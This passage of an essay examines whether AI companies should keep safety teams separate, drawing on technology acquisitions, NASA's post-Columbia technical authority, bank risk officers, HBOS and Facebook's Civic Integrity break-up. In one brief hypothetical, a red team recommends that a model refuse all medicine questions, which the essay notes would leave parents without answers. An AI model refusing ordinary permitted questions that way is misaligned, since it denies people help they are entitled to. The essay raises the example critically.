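A large company that buys a small technology firm must similarly choose whether to keep it as a distinct unit or merge it into one of its own. There are many more of these acquisitions to study than programs like IBM's. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009), in *Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, examined 207 of them by 49 makers of computing and communications hardware. The average target was eight years old and had 93 employees. Buyers folded in 51 percent of the targets. The researchers counted a target as folded in if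 it disappeared from an annual directory of technology firms and operating units.

Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri expected the choice to depend on interdependence, meaning how much the value of one side's work depends on what the other side does. An acquired firm that makes a complete product can carry on much as before, but if it makes a component, its engineers have to adjust whenever the acquirer's engineers change the rest of the system. A shared boss and procedures make that easier.

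The researchers also expected a buyer to have less need for a merger if the two groups of engineers already had common ground, which is knowledge that both sides have and know they have. They measured it with patents, as the share of the target's technology categories in which the buyer had also filed patents. For a purchase that was average in other respects, their results imply roughly these chances of a merger:

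| What the acquired firm makes | Patent categories shared with the buyer | Chance that the buyer folds it in |
|---|---|---|
| A complete product | None | 40% |
| A component | None | 65% |
| A component | Half | 25% |

The last figure is the least certain because the average overlap was only 9 percent, so few firms came near half. The researchers also had to treat firms without patents as having no overlap. The direction of the effect is clearer, because it held when they measured overlap in other ways.

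Each earlier technology acquisition raised by about 19 percent the odds that a buyer would fold the next firm into its own organization. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri suggest that integration gets easier with practice. It could also become a habit, and their data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The study explains what managers chose and assumes they chose sensibly, but it doesn't measure whether the merged firms did better. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006) looked at results in *Organizing for Innovation* and argued that the effect of a merger depends on how far the acquired firm's innovation has come. *Maximizing the benefit from technology-based acquisitions*, a research note from Penn State's Farrell Center, summarizes their findings on later product launches. Firms that hadn't yet launched a product did better when the buyer left them alone, while firms that had launched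 one did better after a merger. Immediate integration slowed new products at first but helped in the longer run.

The note advises against a gradual merger, even though one might seem less harmful. It says a buyer should choose a time when the acquired firm is not in the middle of its most exploratory work, and then act promptly. Harreld's sudden transfer fits that advice fairly well, since he waited until the ventures had a strategy. The note gives only the direction of these effects, so a manager can't use it to work out how many products a firm would lose in a badly timed merger.

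### What absorption costs and what separation costs

A company faces drawbacks whether it absorbs a unit or keeps it separate. An absorbed unit may lose staff, autonomy and its own metrics.

Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri describe how the first two losses happen. In a larger unit, more people influence the results, so each person's reward depends less on their own effort. Talented people whose work is hard to measure may lose interest or leave. The unit also has to accept its host's procedures and managers, which can disrupt the routines that made it good at its work. For a safety team, losing its own measures may be worse than either, because it changes what members look for. For example, a tester who used to ask how a model could hurt someone now also has to consider whether the launch is on time.

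A host organization can neglect a new activity without opposing it. At the printing company RR Donnelley, sales managers were used to selling long contracts and saw no reason to change. They withheld expertise and orders from the digital-printing division, and nobody could blame them because they still met their targets. Employees called the accompanying show of support the "Donnelley nod." Safety staff inside a product team could likewise receive outward support but little actual help.

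If a company keeps the unit apart, it risks late findings, duplicated work and advice that doesn't fit the product. Suppose a red team discovers that a model gives dangerous chemistry instructions to anyone who asks in a rare language. If engineers hear about it early in training, they can add examples that teach the model to refuse, but three days before launch they have to choose between a delay and a hasty filter. A red team that has never seen how people use the product might recommend that the model refuse all questions about medicines, which would stop some abuse but leave many parents without an answer.

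For years, Home Depot duplicated work by running its Expo Design Center stores independently, although the two businesses sold related products and shared a quarter of their vendors. A new chief executive put the buyers at adjacent desks and had them make common purchases together, which saved a great deal of money. Staff can also come to take pride in being separate. The head of a new business at Intel admitted that his staff had sometimes been "different for difference's sake."

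A separate unit's ideas may not spread either. General Motors launched Saturn in 1990 as a new kind of car company, with its own labor practices and sales methods, and hoped that its other divisions would learn from it, but they didn't want to. By 2004 General Motors had tied Saturn closely to its existing factories, marketing and labor contracts.

In simplified form, Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri's argument weighs the two sides like this. A company should fold a unit in if

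g × (1 − s) > L

where g is what the company would gain if the two sides coordinated perfectly, s is the share of that gain that common ground already provides, and L is what the company loses when the unit gives up its autonomy. Suppose g is 10 and L is 6. If the two sides have no common ground, the merger gains 10 and costs 6, so it is worth doing. If common ground already provides half the gain, the merger would add only 5 and still cost 6.

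This offers AI companies an alternative to moving a red team into the product organization. Testers who know how engineers train a model can describe a fault in terms the engineers can act on. They can learn about training while keeping their own manager. Having some former model trainers on the team would help, as would access to training records.

The comparison also assumes that L doesn't rise with interdependence, which is doubtful for safety teams. A firm that makes a component may lose about as much autonomy in a merger as one that makes a complete product. But the safety staff whose work is most closely tied to a launch can also do the most to delay it, so a product manager has the most to gain from controlling them. In that case g and L rise together, and a strong need for coordination is no longer enough to justify a merger.

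### A unit that never earns revenue

IBM's ventures needed protection for a limited time. At first the divisions' financial measures recorded only what a venture cost. Once it had customers, they also recorded what it earned, which gave its new managers their own reason to support it. *Growing New Corporate Businesses* (2016), a comparison of six ventures in large companies, found that the ones that grew had convinced the established units of their value. The units had to believe that they would gain more by combining resources with the venture than lose to it in sales and internal competition.

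A safety team can't make that argument about its most important work, because the harm it prevents never appears in the product organization's accounts. Even a long-established team's finances therefore look like those of an early-stage venture.

Milestones could help, but an AI company would have to rely on them more than IBM did. It might judge a safety team by how many planned tests it finishes, how quickly engineers fix the faults it reports, and how often outsiders find serious faults it missed. At IBM, poor sales would eventually show that a milestone was badly chosen. A safety team may have no such check for years, since a model can be dangerous without causing a disaster, and a careful team can still miss something. So someone who understands the work has to examine its quality, as Thompson and Harreld did in their long monthly meetings.

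Sponsorship is even harder to copy. A sponsor at IBM could hope that the ventures' revenue would justify the support within a few years, but the sponsor of a safety team has to defend its budget every year without that prospect. Thompson held his post for a little over two years, and a casual remark from the chief executive was enough to end the special status of 14 ventures. Ventures with their own revenue could survive losing that status, but a safety team would need a budget and a reporting line that a chief executive couldn't change so easily.

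Harreld's two tests would be particularly harmful for a safety team, because one with a good leader and a clear strategy would pass both and lose its protection just when it was working well. An AI company could instead hand over particular pieces of work. When a red team has developed a reliable test for a known fault, product engineers can run it on every new version, as long as the red team can still check the results. The team can stay separate and look for faults that nobody yet knows how to test for.

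## Independent safety and risk functions at NASA and in banks

NASA's safety offices and the risk departments of banks resemble an AI safety team more closely than IBM's ventures did, because they bring in no revenue of their own and their job includes telling a more powerful part of the organization to wait or stop. Accidents and a financial crisis have also tested them.

### The shuttle program paid for its own safety checks

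The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

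Many of the shuttle's safety staff worked for NASA's field centers, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston, but the shuttle program largely paid for their work. A program's budget affected how much safety it could "buy" from a center, so schedule pressure could affect safety staff even if nobody graded them on launch dates. The Board found that cost and schedule pressures could "easily and unintentionally" influence safety discussions, because the safety staff relied on the program for money and couldn't do detailed analysis of their own. In committee meetings, they almost always knew less than the program's representatives.

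NASA had also muddled the lines of authority. One division chief at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters on safety. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch and also advised the program, so he was assessing his own work. The program manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on the program's safety staff.

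During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. Senior managers heard a three-minute summary of the engineers' 40-minute briefing. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and said very little. An AI company would repeat the managers' mistake if it asked testers to prove a model dangerous but refused them the computing time to run the tests.

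NASA had received earlier warnings about these problems. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programs. NASA created the office within months but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on programs and centers for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended funding safety staff centrally, but NASA didn't do so. A review in 1999 again found the safety organization insufficiently independent. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. A company can likewise create a safety office but leave control of its budget with the product teams.

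The Board also found that NASA had separated system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and that it had too little effect on the shuttle's design as a result. The safety staff were still not independent of the people who funded the shuttle.

### The technical authority and its redesign

The Board found a better model in the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its engineers control the safety requirements, while other people manage cost and schedule. Its director serves for at least eight years, longer than many officials who might want a different decision. The Board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, an outside organization that checks Air Force launches from design to orbit. Those launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, although the two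 groups probably differed in other ways too.

The Board based its main organizational recommendation on these examples. It called for an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. NASA created one but redesigned it within about a year.

| | Before the accident | What the Board recommended | NASA's system after 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Largely from the shuttle program | Directly from headquarters | Separate from programs and projects |
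| Exceptions to technical requirements | The program grants them | Only the technical authority grants them | The technical authority approves exceptions to requirements it owns |
| Reporting line | Tangled between program, centers and headquarters | No responsibility for schedule or program cost | Through the centers to headquarters |
| Launch | Headquarters safety office signs, with little analysis of its own | The technical authority verifies readiness independently | Safety and engineering chiefs can dissent, and the administrator decides |

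The second row may matter most. NASA's exceptions, called waivers, let a shuttle fly with a part that didn't meet a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 percent, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. If the manager who needs the launch also grants the waivers, that manager decides how strict the requirements are in practice. The same is true of a product chief at an AI company who can excuse a model that fails a safety test.

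NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, called warrant holders. The chief engineer appointed them for parts of the shuttle, such as its propulsion, or for disciplines such as software. An agency-wide fund paid for their time, and they did not report to program managers. On questions of human safety, they had as much authority as a program manager, and headquarters settled disputes.

Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, and early in 2006 he moved the authority from these experts to the centers' engineering departments. He wanted the engineers who did the technical work to be clearly accountable for it. Whole departments, rather than individuals, would own the requirements, and they would have to build up their technical skill. NASA set up similar lines of authority for safety and for health. NASA's *ASK Magazine* (2007) describes how these technical authorities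 kept separate funding and also sat on the boards that ran each program. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the redesigned system as a way of carrying out the Board's recommendation.

Griffin (2007), in *The Role of Governance*, defended keeping the two chains of command separate up to the top of the agency. Program managers want to finish on time and within budget, he wrote, while engineers want perfection regardless of either. Under a single chain of command, he argued, one side will dominate, and either the project or the institution will suffer. The Board had worried mainly about programs overruling safety staff, but Griffin also worried about the opposite. His redesign brought the technical authority closer to the engineering, which the Board had found lacking. But a center also has an interest in keeping the programs that employ its people, so its engineers are not entirely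 free of a program's interests.

### Two votes against a launch

The launch of the shuttle Discovery, due in July 2006, was an early and difficult test of the new arrangement. The shuttle was to fly with foam ramps on its fuel tank that engineers had classified as a "probable/catastrophic" danger, which meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

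NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" means an even chance of a catastrophe over 100 flights, the risk was about 0.7 percent per flight and 11 percent over 17. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that risk.

NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against the launch, but Griffin overruled them. He thought waiting had drawbacks too, because the White House wanted the shuttle retired by 2010 and the International Space Station was unfinished. He also argued that the foam endangered the vehicle but not the crew, who could shelter in the station until another shuttle rescued them. O'Connor and Scolese agreed with him about the crew, and each wrote by hand on the launch certificate that he was against the launch but did not object to going ahead. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

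Griffin later cited this decision as evidence that his system worked. It was an improvement on the silence during Columbia's flight, because two senior officials put their objections in writing and the administrator had to accept the risk in public. O'Connor said he had voted no to make sure the decision went to the highest level.

But neither vote could stop the launch. Griffin described the case as an appeal that reached him from below, while O'Connor explained that Griffin had attended the review and accepted the risk before anyone signed, which left nobody to appeal to. Griffin also had to finish the station by 2010. The two chains of command were independent of each other, but both ended with him. An AI company has the same problem if its safety and product chiefs both report to the chief executive. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right, because at a risk of 0.7 percent, even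 a bad decision to launch would end safely more than 99 times in 100.

### Later reviews of the technical authority

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008), by a committee that Congress established to advise NASA on safety, accepted Griffin's redesign but criticized its slow progress. Staff at headquarters and at the Glenn Research Center in Ohio understood the new system. At the Dryden center in California, the panel met no opposition, but people were unsure how to put the system into practice. At centers less involved in human spaceflight, directors had often made the main safety decisions themselves. The panel also wanted the safety authority to check independently whether a program had described a risk properly, and to advise on whether the risk was acceptable. But it found that discussion at shuttle mission meetings had become open and vigorous, and that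 dissent was welcome.

The panel feared that a change of leadership would slow or stop the reform, but in 2018, long after Griffin had left, an internal council decided to keep both the structure and the independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). IBM's special treatment of new businesses had ended after a casual remark from its chief executive. NASA's system was harder to undo quickly because NASA had written it into formal policy and given it its own funding.

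NASA has still had serious failures under this system. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station and had serious technical problems as it docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts stayed about nine months. In February 2026 the agency put the flight in the same mishap category as the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reported that the investigation blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, stressed in NASA's announcement that Boeing had built the capsule but NASA had accepted it and launched people on it. NASA had had a separately funded technical line for almost two decades by then, so having one is evidently not enough by itself. It is much harder to know whether the flight would have gone worse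 without one.

### Chief risk officers and the three lines of defense

A bank starts earning interest as soon as it makes a loan, but the losses may come years later. Many banks therefore appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive who measures risks across the whole bank, proposes limits on them and challenges managers who want to exceed those limits.

This officer usually belongs to a system called the three lines of defense. The business units are the first line, because the people who make loans or trades are responsible for the risks they take. The risk function is the second line, and it sets limits and monitors whether the units keep to them. Internal audit is the third, and it checks afterward whether the other two are doing their jobs. If a lending team wants to finance a large office building, it assesses the borrower, the risk function checks that the loan won't take the bank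 over its limit on property lending, and internal audit may later sample such loans to see whether anyone ignored the limit. At an AI company, the engineers who build a model would be the first line, the safety team the second, and an internal audit team, if the company had one, the third.

The first line knows the most about each loan and also earns the money that pays for the other two lines, a weakness similar to one the Columbia Board found at NASA. How well the system works depends largely on how strong and independent the second line is.

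Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure this at 74 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Their index covers whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience. Ellul and Yerramilli combined these into one score using a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to occur together.

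The index uses pay as a sign of rank. Other executives will probably listen more to a risk officer who earns 80 percent as much as the chief executive than to one who earns 20 percent. But the index does not record what the pay depends on, so an officer whose bonus grew with the bank's lending could score as well as one on a fixed salary. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the two would behave very differently.

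The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance*, reports that companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during the crisis years. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

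Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks. In 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had higher share returns and higher return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland when he and his colleagues wrote their first draft in 2010, so he knew the job well but also had a professional interest in its importance.

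### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

A cautious bank may be more likely to appoint a strong risk officer. If so, the bank's good results would come from its caution, and it would have avoided bad loans even without the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives, and also compared each company with itself in other years. To see why the second step helps, suppose bank A always has a strong risk officer and a tail risk of 3 percent, while bank B starts with a weak officer and a tail risk of 6 percent. Comparing the two banks suggests that a strong officer reduces tail risk by 3 percentage points, even if A has always been careful for other reasons. If B then strengthens its risk function and its tail risk falls to 5 percent, comparing B before and after gives a more believable estimate of 1 point.

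This removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, but a bank's caution can change. B might have a new chief executive who hires a strong risk officer and also cuts back on risky loans, and the officer would then get credit for the cuts too. A bank may also strengthen its risk function because it has just lost money. Ellul and Yerramilli used another method to account for this effect of past risk on present controls, and the association remained. That answers much of the objection, though the officers were not randomly assigned. Aebi and colleagues compared different banks in a single crisis, which gives less protection against the same objection.

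The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a tougher test. It required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019) compared companies that the law forced to make these appointments with companies that already complied, and companies just above each threshold with those just below. It found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

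The study suggests this may be because banks complied with the law but treated it as a nuisance. A bank that doesn't want a strong risk officer can appoint a weak one. Ellul and Yerramilli had measured risk officers' standing and independence, whereas the law could mostly require a title and a reporting line. The two results are therefore compatible, but the later one makes it more likely that some of the apparent benefit came from the banks' own caution. An AI company that creates a chief risk officer under outside pressure can't count on the same results as banks that wanted one.

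### HBOS and the limits of a formal position

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. In Moore (2009), *Paul Moore's memo in full*, a statement to members of Parliament, he described himself as responsible for overseeing whether the bank's executives complied with regulation. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, had approved him for two control functions that every bank had to fill, an official status that no AI company can offer. He reported to the chief financial officer.

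Moore warned that HBOS was "going too fast" and that its aggressive sales and lending were a serious risk to consumers and financial stability, according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*. The journalist Ian Fraser reports Moore's claim that chief executive James Crosby personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore had presented research to the bank's audit committee and board.

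The bank's leaders rejected this account. Crosby told a parliamentary commission that HBOS had not removed Moore for challenging it, and The Herald reported that the former chairman, Lord Stevenson, made similar claims. An investigation by the accounting firm KPMG, which Crosby called completely independent, concluded in April 2005 that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions," as Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* quotes it. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reported that the regulator, the FSA, also rejected Moore's claim that Crosby had fired him for doing his job and his complaint that his successor was unsuitable.

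But KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Moore told the Sunday Herald that KPMG should never have examined his allegations, and he cited the parliamentary commission's criticism of "obvious conflicts of interest" in such work. News reports disagree on whether HBOS or the FSA commissioned the investigation. Crosby resigned as the FSA's deputy chairman in February 2009, after Moore gave evidence to Parliament, but his resignation does not establish why Moore lost his job.

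The motive for the dismissal remains in dispute, but the bank's risk function was clearly weak. The FSA found in late 2002 that HBOS needed stronger risk controls, and a report by PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed this. In December 2004, the month after Moore says he lost his job, the FSA noted improvements but found that the group risk function still had too little influence over the business. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with government support.

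In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described the risk function as a serious weakness in the bank. Group risk had lower status than the lending divisions. Successive directors of group risk had little experience in the field and knew that their best hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a lending division next has a reason to go easy on lending, even if no one makes threats. The same kind of unwritten measure of success can make a tester at an AI company go easy on a launch.

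Moore's official status protected his post but not him. As he pointed out, HBOS could not abolish a function that the regulator required. But it could replace him, and the regulator would then assess his successor. He could warn the audit committee and the board but could not make them act. He also had no secure way to contest his removal, because the firm that investigated and cleared the bank already worked for it. A budget or a reporting line would not have solved this. Someone in his position also needs a rule that the chief executive can't dismiss them unilaterally, and a judge for any dispute who isn't paid by the company.

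### What AI companies have to do without

A bank's risk officer can argue with a lender about numbers that both accept. For a loan, a common calculation is

expected loss = p × s × E

where p is the probability that the borrower defaults, s is the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and E is the amount owed. Take 1,000 loans of $100,000 each. If 2 percent of borrowers default and the bank loses 40 percent of each bad loan, it should expect to lose 20 × $40,000 = $800,000. If the real loss is $3 million, everyone can see that someone misjudged the risk.

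An AI red team has no such calculation. It may find that three in 10,000 attempts get a model to give dangerous instructions. Turning that into expected harm requires estimates of how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how many could have done the same with a search engine. A product manager can dispute each estimate, while the company already tracks the revenue from an earlier launch. Banks also publish their bad loans and markets price bank shares every day, so Ellul and Yerramilli could test whether risk functions worked, but nobody can yet run the same test on AI safety teams.

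AI companies also have few disasters to learn from, so their safety record is hard to interpret. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had flown 112 shuttle missions and lost one shuttle, Challenger, and it still misread the evidence about foam. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. Each safe return made the next foam strike seem more normal, until managers saw it as a maintenance problem. A run of uneventful model releases can mislead a company in the same way. If each release carried a 9 percent chance of disaster, a company would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting through 30 releases without one. Newer models can also do things that earlier ones couldn't, so a good record with earlier models is even weaker evidence that new ones are safe.

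AI regulators are also much weaker than bank regulators. No regulator approves the head of a safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas the FSA approved the people who held control functions at British banks, assessed the banks regularly and could order outside reports on them. Even those powers were not enough at HBOS, where the FSA found the same weakness in 2002 and 2004, and the bank kept lending for four more years.

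## How Facebook and Microsoft dispersed their integrity and ethics teams

Facebook's Civic Integrity unit had its own engineers, so, unlike the shuttle's safety staff, it could build fixes as well as ask for them. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was much smaller and mostly advised the people who designed products. Both companies broke up their teams, saying the work would do more good spread across the company.

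### Facebook's Civic Integrity unit

Facebook's Civic Integrity team started in 2018, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, a 2021 report based on internal documents. It grew out of a product team that made election-day reminders and voter guides. Its new job was to limit political harm on Facebook, such as false claims about voting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to this but at first added no staff, so a small group did both jobs. By late 2020 the team had about 300 people. Former members said they took an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's.

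Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, worked under Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity. In the House January 6th Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022), Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on terrorist and hate groups, said that everyone at a technology company depends on engineers to get things done, but that a unit with its own engineers has less reason to work with others. He had heard complaints that Civic Integrity didn't consult enough, though he called this hearsay.

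The engineers could build safeguards but needed approval to launch them. They had to explain how each proposal would affect growth and engagement (how much people clicked, commented and shared). Facebook's public policy team, which dealt with politicians, had final approval over the unit's work, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023). This is an unfinished, unpublished draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. It takes a strong political line, but it quotes many internal emails and gives dates for most decisions.

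Frances Haugen, a product manager in Facebook's Civic Integrity unit who later disclosed many internal documents, described the unit's weekly review meeting in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). At one of these meetings in 2020, attendees discussed a weakness in how Facebook handled groups, the pages where members post to each other. Facebook couldn't judge a new group until it had some history, so people who lost a violent group could start another with the same name. Haugen said attendees ruled out very aggressive action because it would slightly slow the growth of groups, which means growth counted even in Civic Integrity's own meetings.

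The unit also had to work against a ranking system that other teams had built to maximize engagement. Bloomberg News describes an internal report from October 2019 that found demoting a harmful post by 90 percent often made little difference, because the system amplified some posts hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times would still have 30 times its normal reach after a 90 percent cut.

### What happened to its proposals

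For the 2020 election, Chakrabarti's unit led work on emergency safeguards that Facebook called "break the glass" measures. The company eventually used 63 of them. The table, based mostly on the House committee's staff draft, shows what happened to some of these measures and to other proposals from integrity staff.

| Proposal | What Facebook did | Recorded reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending political groups | Adopted in October 2020, later made permanent | 14.6% of the recommendations people saw for political groups were for ones Facebook later removed, compared with 0.8% for other groups |
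| Demote posts that are probably hate speech | Kept after the election, but only when the system was 70% sure instead of 50% | None given |
| Demote news from low-quality publishers | Delayed until November 7, ended December 10 | Zuckerberg was concerned about changing people's news just before the vote |
| Limit each person to 100 group invitations | Adopted in October, ended December 16 | It slowed the growth of groups |
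| Demote posts that had spread far from the person who first shared them | Refused as a general rule | Haugen said it would reduce the amount of content; Facebook said it would also affect harmless posts |
| Set up a group to study false claims about the election result | Refused | Rosen said it would create an "expectation for action" |

Facebook's dispute over automatic demotion involved a tradeoff between finding more hate speech and wrongly flagging fewer posts. The company normally removed posts automatically only when its software was 95 percent precise, meaning 95 of every 100 posts it flagged broke the rules. At that setting, the software found only about 1 percent of the hate speech on Facebook. Finding 10 percent would have required letting precision fall below 25 percent.

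Suppose there are 10,000 hateful posts. The strict setting catches 100 and wrongly flags about five innocent posts. The looser one catches 1,000 but wrongly flags at least 3,000. Facebook could hardly delete that many innocent posts, so integrity staff proposed demoting each post in proportion to the software's confidence. A post with a 10 percent chance of being hate speech would lose 10 percent of its reach. One employee called this the most meaningful tool they had found against hate speech. In April 2020 Zuckerberg restricted it because of its effect on "meaningful social interactions," Facebook's main measure of engagement. He later allowed the full-strength version only as an emergency measure, and Facebook used it from late October until December 3.

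For the limit on invitations, for example, Facebook could measure the growth it lost but not the harm it prevented. Some users sent hundreds of invitations a day, and in groups supporting "Stop the Steal," the movement that denied Donald Trump's defeat, 0.3 percent of members sent 30 percent of all invitations. An earlier proposal for a limit, prompted by false claims about vaccines, had received a "hard 'no'" from Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Facebook assessed the 2020 limit the following February, nearly two months after turning it off, and found that it had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 percent and new memberships by 3 to 5 percent. The evidence of its benefit was anecdotal. The limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the first Stop the Steal group on November 4, and 250 the next day.

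The staff draft attributes Facebook's inaction mostly to fear of angering Republican politicians, more than to concern about growth. Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist there, told the committee that Facebook had objective measures of news quality but avoided using them because they affected right-leaning publishers more. An internal document from December 2020 says public policy staff "commonly veto launches" that would hurt politically sensitive people or organizations. In reply, Facebook told Bloomberg News that it also consulted staff in engineering, human rights, safety and other areas on its content rules. If the draft is right, taking growth figures out of the unit's reviews would have solved only part of the problem, because the policy staff could still have blocked its proposals.

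### The reorganization of December 2020

On December 2, 2020, a month after the election, Facebook told the unit's staff that it was splitting them up among teams in a larger organization called Central Integrity, under Rosen. The Information, which broke the news, reported that Chakrabarti was on leave and expected to look for another role. He left the company in 2021.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, said in a CNN interview posted by Media Matters that "we didn't dissolve that team" and that it had become part of a bigger one. She said several teams had been learning separately how to label false claims and build information centers, and the company wanted them to share what they knew. She said the company had also increased the number of people working on these problems. This is a reasonable argument for a merger, which resembles Home Depot's decision to seat two groups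 of buyers together.

Internal records also point to friction between Civic Integrity and other teams as a reason for the change. The change wasn't a sudden reaction to the election, since Facebook had discussed it for months and Chakrabarti had commented on proposals in the summer and fall. In an email to the head of News Feed, the main page where users see posts, Rosen said he was keeping that team's "rocky relationship" with Civic Integrity very much in mind. He also wrote in Chakrabarti's performance review that meeting expectations would require "zero drama" in work with other teams. Chakrabarti saw this as a way to discourage dissent.

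Rosen may have had a fair complaint about how the unit worked with others. But a safety team that objects to launches will probably cause some friction, so a manager who grades its head on avoiding friction also rewards that person for objecting less, even if growth and revenue aren't part of the review.

Staff disagreed about the break-up. Haugen told Congress that it felt like a "betrayal" of promises to people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. In an interview that Fortune (2021) reported, she said the break-up was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough to keep the platform from being dangerous. Fishman, whose team had little to do with the unit, told the committee he had no strong view and that technology companies "love to reorg."

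In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen also said that she had a new boss after the break-up and spent months rebuilding her credibility and learning how to make her case in another part of the company. The reorganization was supposed to spread the unit's experience, but it also led her to take her concerns outside the company. She contacted Horwitz, a reporter, on the day of the break-up.

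### Whether the break-up contributed to January 6

Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, 35 days after the announcement. The best evidence that the break-up mattered comes from an investigation by ProPublica and The Washington Post, which used data on about 100,000 public Facebook groups. Before the election, members of Civic Integrity and other staff formed a task force that removed nearly 400 political groups for violent or hateful content. The task force ended when Facebook broke up the unit. Between the election and January 6, removals slowed while at least 650,000 posts in public groups attacked the legitimacy of the result. A former member of the task force said Facebook "took its eye off the ball." Removals rose again only in the week of the attack.

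But the unit still existed for 29 of the 64 days between the election and the attack. By the end of November, staff had counted 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against only 43 of them. Facebook had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so moderators could act only when a group broke some other rule. Chakrabarti's unit couldn't write such a rule alone, and Rosen had refused even to let him set up a group to study the problem.

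Facebook was also ending its emergency measures at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing the unit from the effect of ending those measures. The company had some grounds for ending them, since its metrics for violent speech had returned to pre-election levels and its security staff judged on December 7 that the protests were losing momentum. January 6 became a major target for protesters only after a tweet by Trump on December 19.

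After the attack, Facebook restored many of the measures within days, although the unit no longer existed. It evidently still had people who could operate them but hadn't decided to use them. Breaking up the unit probably made Facebook slower to find and remove dangerous groups, but the evidence doesn't show that keeping the unit would have prevented the attack or made it smaller. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one set of measures, and noted that many of them had stayed in place until the inauguration. That answers the claim that Facebook caused the attack, but not the narrower complaint that it relaxed its protections too soon.

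### Meta's later teams and its automated reviews

In April 2021 Facebook broke up the team behind CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders see which posts were spreading. The team had run almost independently since Facebook bought it in 2016. CrowdTangle's data could embarrass the company, and *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reported that the breakup followed a yearlong fight among executives over how much the company should reveal. Facebook reassigned some of the team's staff and moved CrowdTangle into the integrity organization, which had just absorbed Civic Integrity.

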